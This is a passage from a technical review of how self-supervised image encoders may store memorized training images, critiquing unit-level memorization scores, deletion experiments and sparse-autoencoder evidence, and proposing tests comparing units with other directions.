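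Wang and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from units to images. They took the 26 units with the highest UnitMem in the last layer of the ResNet9, about a tenth of that layer, and looked up the SSLMem of the image that activated each unit most:

| Units that peak on the image | Number of images | Average SSLMem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.694 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.813 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.857 |
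| 5 | 1 | 0.891 |

The average candidate has an SSLMem of about 0.34 in a SimCLR encoder, so all these images are strongly memorized, and the more strongly memorized ones produce the peak activation in more units. This is the best evidence that high UnitMem is related to memorization, but it has the same weakness as the comparison of the two sets. Atypical images tend to have a high SSLMem, and they may activate several units unusually strongly just because of how they look.

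Even in this evidence, images and units do not match one to one. The 26 units peak on only 15 images, and five units peak on the most memorized image. If each unit's peak were chosen at random from 5,000 images, we would expect 325/5,000, or about 0.07, pairs of units to share a peak. The table contains 21 such pairs. The encoder may have stored the most memorized image in all five units, the five units may detect similar things, or the image may be extreme in some way, such as having very saturated colours. If the encoder stored it in all five, deleting one would probably leave much of the memory in place.

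### Training a unit on one image

Wang and colleagues also tried to put an image into a unit and check whether UnitMem registered it. Their model was a benchmark for language models, in which researchers fine-tune a few neurons and test whether a localization method finds the memorization there. They used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10 with SimSiam, because SimCLR needs other images as negatives and cannot train on one image alone. In the last convolutional layer they chose the unit with the highest UnitMem and an inactive unit with a score of 0. They then trained the encoder further on a single image from the test set, and in two further versions on 300 different test images and on 300 copies of one image. These are the scores after 1,000 epochs:

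| Further training | Most selective unit | Inactive unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0 |
| One test image | 0.826 | 0.011 |
| 300 different test images | 0.828 | 0.051 |
| 300 copies of one image | 0.862 | 0.081 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that UnitMem correctly detects the increase in memorization in both units. However, the selective unit already scored 0.754 before the encoder had trained on the test image. They say they chose this image because it activated the unit, the most selective in the layer, more than any other image did. A score of 0.754 means that it activated the unit about seven times as strongly as the other images did on average. If their account is right, a unit can have a high UnitMem score without having memorized the image that activates it most.

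Training on one image did not make the inactive unit store that image either. The unit scored 0.011, whereas a unit that responded only to the test image would score 1. Its strongest response to any image was only about 2% above its average response to the rest, so the training had made it respond almost equally to all of them.

Training on 300 different images raised the selective unit's score as much as training on one. If the increase meant that the unit had stored one image, spreading the training over 300 should have weakened it. Wang and colleagues emphasize that training on 300 copies of one image had a larger effect, but the copies also made each batch 300 times as large as in the single-image version.

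It is also unclear which units changed. In their summary of the results, Wang and colleagues report that the scores of the two chosen units rose while all others stayed the same. In their description of the procedure, however, they say that the software could not train single units, so they froze every layer except the last convolutional one and trained that. In a standard ResNet18 this layer has 512 channels, and training all of them would normally change many scores. If it did, the encoder could have stored the image across hundreds of units, with only part of it in the two chosen ones.

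In the same description, the figures are highest activations, not UnitMem scores. If that is right, the starting value of 0.754 is not a counterexample, and the experiment shows only that training on an image can strengthen a unit's response to it. Either way, the test cannot show how often UnitMem gives a high score to a unit that has stored nothing. A better test would store known images in known units of an encoder, then check whether UnitMem gives high scores to those units and no others.

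### Deleting selective units

To test whether high-scoring units matter, Wang and colleagues set some units of a ResNet9 to zero and measured the accuracy of a linear probe on three data sets. The encoder had trained on CIFAR10. With 10% of the units in every layer deleted, the results were:

| Deleted units | CIFAR10 | SVHN | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Highest UnitMem | 53.0% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
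| Random | 58.1% | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Lowest UnitMem | 62.6% | 72.3% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR10, deleting the high-scoring units lowered accuracy by about five points more than deleting random ones. Accuracy varied by about 1.8 points across ten random choices, so the difference is probably real. Deleting 20% of the units gave the same order, with accuracies of 48.3%, 51.3% and 54.8%.

Wang and colleagues interpret this through the earlier finding that memorization helps an encoder generalize. If high-scoring units hold memorized images, and memorized images help with new ones, then deleting those units should do the most harm. The second premise has good support. Removing memorized images from the training data lowers linear-probe accuracy more than removing random ones, and Wang, Kaleem and colleagues found the same pattern when the later task was to label every pixel of an image. Removing the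 20,000 most memorized ImageNet images lowered the score on that task from 45.4 to 43.8, while removing 20,000 random ones lowered it to 44.4.

However, that experiment removed images before training rather than deleting units, which removes whatever those units do for every image. An encoder that never trains on an unusual photograph may also lack a feature that it would have learned from that photograph and used for other images. The harm from removing the image therefore doesn't show that any unit had stored it.

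The deletion results are easier to explain if the high-scoring units carry features that many images share. The experiment removed about 112 of the 1,120 units in the eight convolutional layers. This lowered CIFAR10 accuracy by five points more than removing random units did, which corresponds to about 500 extra errors on 10,000 test images the encoder had never seen. If each removed unit had held one training image, the loss of that image would have had to account for four or five of those errors on average.

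The losses on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, are even harder to attribute to stored photographs. When Wang and colleagues deleted the top 10% of units across the whole network instead of layer by layer, accuracy fell to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% when they deleted random units. A stored picture of one frog or truck should help little with reading digits, but an edge or texture detector could help in recognizing both objects and digits.

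The order of the results may follow from the formula itself. A unit with a UnitMem of 0 has the same activation for every image and carries no information about which image the encoder received. Units with low scores come close to this, so deleting them should do little harm. The activations of units with high scores vary more between images, so deleting those units removes more information, whether they detect a common texture or one photograph.

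In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues checked that replacing layers reduced memorization as well as accuracy. They replaced layers of a CIFAR10 encoder with the corresponding layers of an encoder trained on STL10, and the LayerMem of a replaced layer always dropped. They did not run this check on units. They argue that it is not possible to delete the units behind one image and look for a loss of performance on it, because a self-supervised encoder does not predict labels. But SSLMem needs no labels, so it could measure whether the deletion reduced memorization of that image.

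### Mislabelled images in classifiers

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) describes a deletion test for single images in a classifier trained with labels. The researchers trained a ResNet9 on CIFAR10 after randomly mislabeling 10% of the images. The network learned nearly all the wrong labels, which it could do only by memorizing them. For a given image, the researchers looked for the unit whose removal would most increase the loss on that image without increasing it on others. They set that unit to zero and repeated the search until the network's prediction for the image changed.

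They did this for 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images. On average, changing the prediction required deleting 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Fewer than ten units were enough for more than 90% of the mislabelled images. Accuracy on the rest of the training data was also about 10 points higher after the deletions for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones. The units were scattered over many layers.

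Maini and colleagues therefore tested two things that Wang and colleagues' deletions left open, whether deleting units worsens performance on the target image and whether it preserves performance on other images. Their conclusion that memorization is confined to a few units still goes somewhat beyond the result. If a picture of a truck is labelled "frog", the network's general features all favour "truck", and the network answers "frog" only if what it memorized outweighs them. A small disturbance may be enough to change the answer, even if the five deleted units hold only a fraction of what the network stored.

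A self-supervised encoder has no wrong labels to learn, so the closer comparison is with atypical images that have the right label. The counts of 5.1 and 15.7 units do not cover these images, which Maini and colleagues found harder to localize. They reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it only on typical images, with the other layers frozen. The network still classified all the atypical images correctly whichever layer they reset, so no single layer was essential.

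Maini and colleagues also showed that training can confine a network's memorization to chosen units. They left some units active for every image and gave each image a small additional set, active only when the network trained on that image. After training on CIFAR10, they switched off all the additional units. Accuracy on mislabelled images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network then misclassified were ambiguous or unusual.

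Researchers could use the same procedure to run the missing check on UnitMem by training a self-supervised encoder with units tied to particular images and seeing whether those units receive the highest scores. Because the training assigns the units in advance, this would also show how many other units score just as high. It would not show that ordinary training ties units to particular images.

### Image generators and the limits of deletion

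The outcome is easier to see in image generators, because a memorized picture either reappears or does not. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) studied 500 text prompts that make Stable Diffusion copy all or part of a training image. They looked for neurons with unusually strong activations in the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. They switched these neurons off, then back on one at a time to rule out those that made no difference.

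For prompts that reproduced a training image exactly, the median number of remaining neurons was four, and for 28 prompts only one remained. Switching these neurons off reduced the generated picture's similarity to the original from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 0.80. No experiment on self-supervised encoders has yet produced comparable evidence linking a single unit to a single image.

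Some of those neurons were not specific to one image. Two of them accounted for 17% of the prompts with exact copies, and Hintersdorf and colleagues associate one with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. So a neuron can be necessary for copying one photograph because it handles pictures of that kind. They also state that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out.

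*Finding DoRI*, whose authors include several of the same researchers, tested whether switching off the neurons selected by the 2024 method erased memorized images from the generator. The generator could reproduce 98% of a set of memorized images from their prompts with those neurons active, and 20% with them switched off. The researchers then adjusted the numerical form of each prompt for 50 steps to bring the image back, and the share rose to 99%. The same procedure recovered almost none of the images that the generator had not memorized, so the adjusted prompts were not simply supplying the images.

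The adjustment worked from almost any starting point. In one experiment, all 100 random starting points led back to the same memorized picture. The neurons and weights that the localization methods selected for the resulting triggers overlapped about as much as those selected for different pictures. Retraining the whole generator worked better than deletion and reduced the share of recoverable images to 2%.

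*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* argues for localization. Suppressing the three attention heads in each early layer that responded most to the prompt greatly reduced copying, while suppressing the three that responded least had almost no effect. A milder form of suppression in the first four of 16 layers reduced the average similarity to the training images from 0.512 to 0.158. These tests used the original prompts, so they do not address the objection in *Finding DoRI* that a deletion can prevent one way of retrieving an image without removing the image from the network.

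An encoder has no prompt, but deleting a unit could mislead in a similar way. The deletion might disturb the encoder's response to the views that researchers used to find the unit, while its response to other views still shows a trace of the image. A test on encoders should therefore use fresh augmentations after the deletion and include a second measure, such as recovering the object from a crop of the background.

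### A test for one unit and one image

The SSLMem experiments already provide most of what is needed to test whether training on an image affects a unit's selectivity, since they use 5,000 candidate images to train only encoder f and 5,000 others to train only the reference encoder g. The test would pool these 10,000 images and find the one that activates each unit of f most. If training on an image has no effect on selectivity, that image should be one of the candidates for about half of the units.

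For the 26 most selective units, the count expected by chance is about 13. A moderate excess would be weak evidence, because several units often peak on the same image. If the peaks cluster as they did in the ResNet9, the standard deviation of the count is about 4.1, compared with 2.5 for independent units. Even 20 out of 26 could then be luck, so researchers would need to repeat the count with several pairs of encoders.

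The next step is to compare a unit's response to one image with and without training on it. Unit 77 of f has no natural counterpart in g, because the two encoders may arrange their features differently. One solution is to choose, for each unit u of f, the unit v of g whose activations on the 40,000 shared images correlate most strongly with those of u. Let r be a unit's activation for an image divided by its average for the shared images. The effect of training on image x is then

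$$E(u,x)=r_f(u,x)-r_g(v,x)$$

Suppose that a unit in an encoder trained on a particular photograph of a car responds to that photograph ten times as strongly as to the average image. If the corresponding unit in an encoder trained without the photograph responds 9.5 times as strongly, the encoder did not need the photograph to develop this selectivity. If the corresponding unit responds only 1.5 times as strongly, training on the photograph is the likely cause.

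Researchers would choose each image because its activation in f is extreme, and extreme values tend to be less extreme in any second encoder. To correct for this, they should repeat the calculation for units of f that peak on images only g was trained on. If f memorized the candidates, E would be larger for them than for these images.

The last step is to delete the unit and measure SSLMem again. Replacing the unit's activation with its average over the shared images is better than setting it to zero, because images with average activation then keep the same representation. Researchers also need to scale each representation to length one before measuring distances between views.

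For example, suppose two views of an image have the representations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and the first unit's average activation is 1. After scaling to unit length, the views are 0.14 apart. Replacing the first unit's activation with its average gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which are 1.0 apart after scaling, so the deletion has separated the views. Without scaling, the distance is 1.41 both before and after. Fixing one coordinate in the last layer can never increase the unscaled distance between two views, so a test using unscaled distances would not detect this loss.

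The deletion should cover both u in f and its counterpart v in g. If both units detect the same concept, the views will move apart in both encoders, and SSLMem, which depends on the difference, will change little. If only f learned the feature from the image, the score will fall. The main explanations then lead to different predictions:

| What the unit does | Response of its counterpart in g | SSLMem of its image after deletion | Other images |
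|---|---|---|---|
| Stores one photograph | Ordinary | Falls sharply | Hardly change |
| Detects a concept that many training images share | Equally strong | Hardly changes | Views of images with the concept move apart in both encoders |
| Detects a concept learned from one photograph | Ordinary | Falls sharply | Views of unseen images with the concept move apart in f |
| Carries part of a memory spread over many units | Somewhat weaker | Falls slightly | Scores of other memorized images may also fall slightly |

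Since five units in the ResNet9 responded most strongly to its most memorized image, deleting each unit on its own may not be enough. Researchers could borrow the search that Maini and colleagues used, repeatedly removing the unit whose deletion lowers an image's SSLMem most, until the score has halved. As a control, they could delete random units with similar average activations. The deletions require no further training, and the last layer of a ResNet9 has only 256 units to try. The number of units it takes to halve the score would measure how concentrated the memory is.

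## Directions across many units, for classes and for single images

If halving an image's SSLMem required deleting dozens of units, the encoder would be storing the image along a direction across many units. Researchers look for the directions of class concepts in nearly the same way, so it is easy to mistake one kind of direction for the other.

### Finding a direction

To find a concept direction, Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it. They needed few examples, in some experiments only 30 pictures from a search engine. To check a direction, they ranked other pictures by how closely their activations aligned with it. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits and ties. The classifier uses anything that separates the two sets of pictures,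 including unintended differences.

The classifier's weights are also a poor guide to which units carry a concept. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction used to read a concept from the direction in which the network writes it. Suppose a wheel of strength a adds a to unit 1, while a bright background of strength b adds b to both units. The activations are then (a + b, b), and subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives a. The reading direction therefore has a negative weight on unit 2, although wheels never change that unit.

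To recover the writing direction, researchers measure how much each unit's activation varies with the value they read. If wheels and backgrounds vary independently, this measure is 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2. Researchers need the writing direction to find where an encoder stores an image, so a classifier that uses many units to recognize an image does not show that all those units store it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds directions without labels. Researchers train it on the activations of an encoder whose parameters stay fixed. It learns a set of directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and approximates each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most of the weights in the sum at zero. Each direction, together with its weight for a given image, is called a feature, and researchers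 interpret it by looking at the images for which its weight is largest.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares CLIP's own units with autoencoder features. The pictures that most strongly activated a unit had little in common, whereas the autoencoder features captured single attributes that many images share, such as blond hair or a background of land or water.

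### The best case for class-level structure

Class directions should be prominent in self-supervised encoders because augmented views of different images in the same class overlap. In *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) build on an idea from *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) to explain how these overlaps bring a class's representations together. They use a graph that links two images if they share a view. Two car images with no view in common can still have nearby representations if a chain of other car images connects them. If the representation of every view lies within a distance c of its image's representation, the representations of two images k links apart are at most 2kc apart. For c = 0.01 and five links, this bound is 0.1.

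In the extreme case, c is zero and a chain of overlaps connects every car to every other. All cars then have the same representation, so the encoder's output would have only class-level structure and no information specific to any one car.

Low loss is not enough to produce this result. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which an encoder brings each image's views together perfectly and spreads different images out evenly, yet classification from its representations is no better than guessing. The augmentations must also link images within a class without linking different classes. If they are too strong, they create overlaps between classes as well.

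In practice, augmented views of different images seem to overlap very little, even within a class. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, trained a ResNet18 to identify which of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR10 class a view came from. On new views of the same images, it was right more than 99.5% of the time, even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations.

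Saunshi and colleagues conclude that class structure depends on the type of network as well as on the augmentations. In one experiment, they added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image as an identifying mark, so that augmented views of different images could not overlap. A ResNet ignored the marks and still learned features useful for classification. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, reached a much lower contrastive loss but classified images little better than chance.

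The experiment shows that an encoder can do well on the contrastive task using information unrelated to classes. However, it isn't evidence of memorization, because Saunshi and colleagues measured both loss and accuracy on new images. The networks had learned to detect identifying marks, including marks that weren't in the training images.

### What remains after subtracting the class mean

A representation can be split into two parts:

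$$f(x)=\mu_c+r(x)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean representation of the image's class, and $r(x)$ is the remainder. In an encoder with only class-level structure, every remainder would be close to zero.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that remainders shrink along some directions and stay large along others. For two classes i and j, they took the variance of class i along the line between the two class means and divided it by the squared distance between the means:

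$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{u_{ij}^{\top}\Sigma_i\,u_{ij}}{\lVert\mu_j-\mu_i\rVert^2}$$

The unit vector $u_{ij}$ points from one class mean to the other, and $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of class i. In SimCLR, VICReg, MAE and DINOv2 encoders trained for 1,000 epochs on a subset of ImageNet, the ratio fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.125. A similar ratio that counts the variance in every direction fell only modestly.

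A ratio of 0.0625 means that the standard deviation along the line is a quarter of the distance between the means. An image is therefore closer to the wrong mean only if it lies more than two standard deviations from its own mean, towards the other class. About 2.3% of images would do so under a bell curve, and at most 20% could under any distribution with this variance.

Almost all of a representation's variance can lie in directions other than those that separate the classes. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra and colleagues give exact formulas for two equally common classes when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With 256 coordinates, the difference between the class means accounts for at most 1/256 of the total variance, or 0.4%, even if one direction separates the classes perfectly. By the same reasoning, differences among the means of ten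 classes account for at most 9/256, or 3.5%. Real encoders meet these conditions only approximately, but methods such as VICReg push encoders toward them.

A large remainder is not evidence of memory either, because part of it consists of features shared by smaller groups within a class. For example, a direction that separates two species of badger would belong to the remainder if both species had the same class label. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) found in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* that representations align with semantic classes at several levels of a hierarchy, and that this alignment increases during training and in deeper layers.

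Subtracting the class mean from an image's representation does not isolate memory, because the remainder also contains ordinary detail such as the colour of a car, the camera angle or the light. An encoder can compute such details for photographs it has never seen, and Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti found the same pattern of variance in test images as in training images. Only the part that would change if the encoder had trained without the image is due to memory. Memory can also shift an image along a class direction, as in the photograph of a dam that the déjà vu test recovered from a patch of water.

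### An image can have a direction without having a unit

Suppose a layer has 256 units and the representations of 50,000 images have length 1 and point in random directions. The projection of one image's representation onto its own direction is 1. The other images' projections onto that direction average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or 0.0625. The highest of them is about 4.2 standard deviations above the average, or 0.26, so any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 separates this image from all the others.

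No single unit identifies the image in this way. A typical unit has an absolute activation of only about 0.06 for it, and about 16,000 of the other images have an activation at least that large in the same unit. UnitMem measures units one at a time, so it would not show that the layer can single out this image.

Deleting units one at a time wouldn't reveal it either, because each deletion removes only about 0.004 of the image's projection onto its own direction. With m units left, the image's projection is about m/256, and the highest projection among the other images is about 4.2√m/256. The image's projection therefore remains the highest until only about 18 of the 256 units are left.

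The representations in this calculation are random and untrained, so none of this is memory. An untrained network also gives different outputs for different images, so many images should have their own directions there too. So should many photographs that a trained encoder has never seen. An image's direction is evidence of memory only if it identifies new views of the image better in an encoder trained on that image than in a reference encoder.

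Unlike the activations in this example, real activations are never negative after a ReLU, so all the representations point partly in the same direction. Researchers would need to subtract the layer's average activations before comparing projections.

### Superposition and stored training examples

Random vectors show that many images can have separate directions in one layer. A layer with 256 units has room for only 256 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that uses more must work despite some interference between them. Representing more features than there are units in this way is called superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives superposition as one explanation for units that respond to several unrelated things.

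In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. For example, three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present at that strength, their projections are only 0.5 each. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

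Memorized training examples fit this condition perfectly, because a network processes each example separately and two of them are never present at once. Henighan and colleagues tested the idea with their two-unit networks. On average, only about ten of each input's 10,000 numbers were not zero, and the network had to reconstruct the input x from two hidden values:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

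What the network stored depended on the number of training examples. With small training sets, the examples formed a regular polygon, while the directions for the features formed no clear pattern. With large sets, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. The error on new inputs peaked between these two regimes.

Adam Jermyn reproduced the pattern in a replication published with the paper, but his networks switched to storing features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He also varied how often each feature occurred and found that the networks switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, regardless of the set's size. *More findings on memorization and double descent*, by Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced most of the results with a tenth as many features.

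Two follow-ups are relevant to photographs. Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and the network stored it alongside four general features. A network can therefore store a single example and shared features in the same units. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn and two of the original authors reported that the most confusing results at intermediate dataset sizes came from poor optimization. As the training set grew from about 1,000 to 500,000 examples, the networks that fit the training data best gradually shifted from storing single examples to storing clusters of related ones.

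A leave-one-out test could easily miss a direction for a cluster of training examples, which is neither a class nor a single image. Suppose an encoder has one direction for ten similar photographs of the same car. Removing one photograph from the training set would hardly change the direction, because the other nine would maintain it. All ten could then have a low SSLMem even if the direction does not respond to any other car.

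The toy results show that a network can store many more examples than it has units without giving any example a unit of its own. Image encoders might do the same, but the toy results don't predict that they will. Image encoders may also arrange their examples differently. The toy inputs were almost unrelated to one another when the sets were small, whereas any two photographs of cars have much in common. The toy networks also had to reconstruct their inputs exactly, while SimCLR has to match different views of an image. Henighan and colleagues describe it as an open question whether their account applies to real models at all.

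If Jermyn's threshold extends to image encoders, they might learn common traits as shared features and store some rare ones with the image they came from. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images of cars, so wheels appear far more than ten times, but a particular odd reflection may appear only once. This idea fits the high SSLMem of atypical images, but the toy experiments did not test it, because all their features were equally common.

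### Whether units are special

Looking for stored images in single units makes sense only if units differ from other directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that units do not. In AlexNet and a small network for handwritten digits, they compared single units with random directions, which combine many units. For each unit or direction, they collected the images with the highest values. The images for a random direction seemed as closely related as those for a unit. For instance, the images for one random direction were handwritten 2s with a loop at the lower left.

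The rotation test in *Network Dissection* suggests the opposite, since rotating AlexNet's representation removed most of the concepts that matched single units. The larger the rotation, the more concepts it removed. The longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found a large drop both in an AlexNet trained on scenes and in one trained on ImageNet.

The two results are compatible because the studies used different standards. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether the top images had something in common. Similar images have similar activations, so the images at the far end of almost any direction will look somewhat alike. *Network Dissection* compared the areas where a unit was most active with outlines that people had drawn around named concepts, and counted a match when the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area. Random directions passed this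 low threshold much less often than units did. Units therefore match named concepts unusually well, although other directions also have some meaning.

Neither test measured memorization, since Szegedy and colleagues used images that the networks had not trained on and *Network Dissection* used a separate collection of labelled pictures. Single units may also be less special in networks trained without labels. *Network Dissection* included several early self-supervised versions of AlexNet, trained on tasks such as colouring pictures or solving jigsaw puzzles, and these had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

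In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra and colleagues show that an idealized self-supervised loss determines the best representation only up to a rotation, so it does not favour any set of axes. Rotating the outputs of SimCLR's projection head likewise leaves every cosine, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Inside the network, however, a ReLU acts on each unit separately and would give different results after a rotation, so individual hidden units have a special role in the computation even though the loss does not favour them.

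Batch normalization may weaken the special role of single units. In *Network Dissection*, it reduced the number of concepts that matched single units, perhaps because it lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training. ResNets normally include batch normalization, so single units may be less special in the encoders from the UnitMem experiments than the AlexNet evidence suggests.

### Features that respond to very few images

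Sparse autoencoders allow a more recent comparison. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scored directions from all layers of DINOv2 by how well they capture a broad category that includes several narrower ones:

| Directions | Number tested | Score above 0.75 | Score above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
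| Autoencoder features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

The comparison clearly favours the learned features over single units. No unit scored above 0.99, but about 60 would have if units did so as often as these features. The comparison does not show that units are worse than random vectors, because at the random vectors' rate we would expect fewer than one unit above 0.99. The result also concerns only broad categories, so a unit that stored one photograph would correctly get a low score.

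Evidence about narrow features is less direct. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Its transcoders for CLIP had 589,824 features. About 95% of them were inactive for any given image, so the average feature was active for about 5% of images, or 65,000 in a collection the size of ImageNet. Most activations were small, and a few were very large.

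Features that stored single images would produce such a long tail, but so would rare concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines CLIP features that are active less than 0.1% of the time, in both trained and randomly initialized autoencoders. It shows images from across each feature's activation range, not just those that activate it most strongly, to check whether the feature has a consistent meaning. A feature active 0.1% of the time could still respond to about 1,300 images in a set of 1.3 million, far too many for a memory of one photograph.

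*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses autoencoders with random directions as a control for those trained on DINOv2. The trained autoencoders reconstructed every layer better, with fewer active features. In the densest case, an average of 552 features were active per image patch, so features were not necessarily rare.

These comparisons with random vectors or random autoencoders change the directions but keep the encoder the same. They can show that learned directions describe the encoder's activations better than random ones do, but finding out how the encoder would respond to an image if it had not trained on it would require a reference encoder.

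An autoencoder may also memorize images itself. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* trained each of its autoencoders on patches from 4,000 images, and some of them had 6,144 features. Reconstructing a limited set of examples is much the same task that Henighan and colleagues gave their toy networks. If one of an autoencoder's features responds to a single image, the autoencoder may have stored that image even if the encoder did not.

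### Comparing units and directions on the same images

One experiment could test units, random directions and learned directions together. It would reuse encoders f and g from the SSLMem experiments by Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, which share most of their training images but each have 5,000 of their own. The test would have four steps:

1. Record the last layer's activations for several augmented views of every image, and subtract each unit's average over the shared images.
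2. Collect three sets of directions in f: its 256 units, 256 random directions from a rotation, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder trains on f's activations for all 50,000 images.
3. For each direction, use half of the views to find the image with the highest average projection among the 10,000 that only one encoder trained on.
4. Use the other half of the views to measure how many standard deviations that image lies above the average, and count how many of the highest peaks belong to images from f's training set.

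If the encoder does not memorize single images, the split should be about even for each set of directions, as in the earlier test for units. Training the autoencoder on both groups of images is important because any image it memorizes is then equally likely to come from either group, so its own memorization should not skew the split.

Comparing units with random directions tests whether units are special. Suppose that training on a photograph raises one unit's activation for it by 10 standard deviations and leaves the other 255 units unchanged. If the units are uncorrelated and equally variable, a typical direction after a random rotation has a weight of about 1/16 on that unit, so activation along it changes by only about 0.6 standard deviations. Ordinary differences between images would hide an effect of that size. If the encoder instead spread the same change evenly over all 256 units,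 the effect would be about 0.6 standard deviations both in each unit and in a typical random direction.

The main explanations therefore predict different results:

| What f contains | Peaks in units | Peaks in random directions | Peaks in learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images stored in single units | Mostly f's own images | About even | Mostly f's own images |
| Images stored across many units | About even | About even | Mostly f's own images |
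| Rare shared concepts, no memory of single images | About even | About even | About even |

The weak point is the autoencoder, which may fail to find the directions in which f stored its images. An even result in all three columns would then be misleading. A further check avoids this problem by giving every image its own direction, the average representation of half of its views. Researchers would project the remaining views onto that direction and measure how far they stand out from other images. They would do this separately in f and in g, so they would not need to match units between the two encoders. Images that only one encoder trained on should stand out more in that encoder.

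That check can detect memory but not show how many units are involved, because an image's own direction also reflects its ordinary content. To remove most of this content, researchers could use the shared images to find the rotation R that best aligns g's representations with f's. For an image that only f trained on, the difference f(x) − Rg(x) would then contain the effect of training on it, plus some error from the imperfect match. After scaling this difference to length one, with a weight $w_i$ for each unit, they could calculate

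$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^4}$$

N, the effective number of units, is 1 if the whole difference lies in one unit and 5 if it is spread evenly over five. The difference might be spread over five units for the image that activated five of the ResNet9's units most strongly. A random direction in a layer of 256 units has an N of about 86.

Repeating the calculation on test images, which neither encoder trained on, would show how large and how concentrated the matching error is. If f stores images in single units, the differences should be larger for its own training images than for test images, and their N should be only a few units. If the differences are larger but N stays near 86, the memory is spread across the layer.
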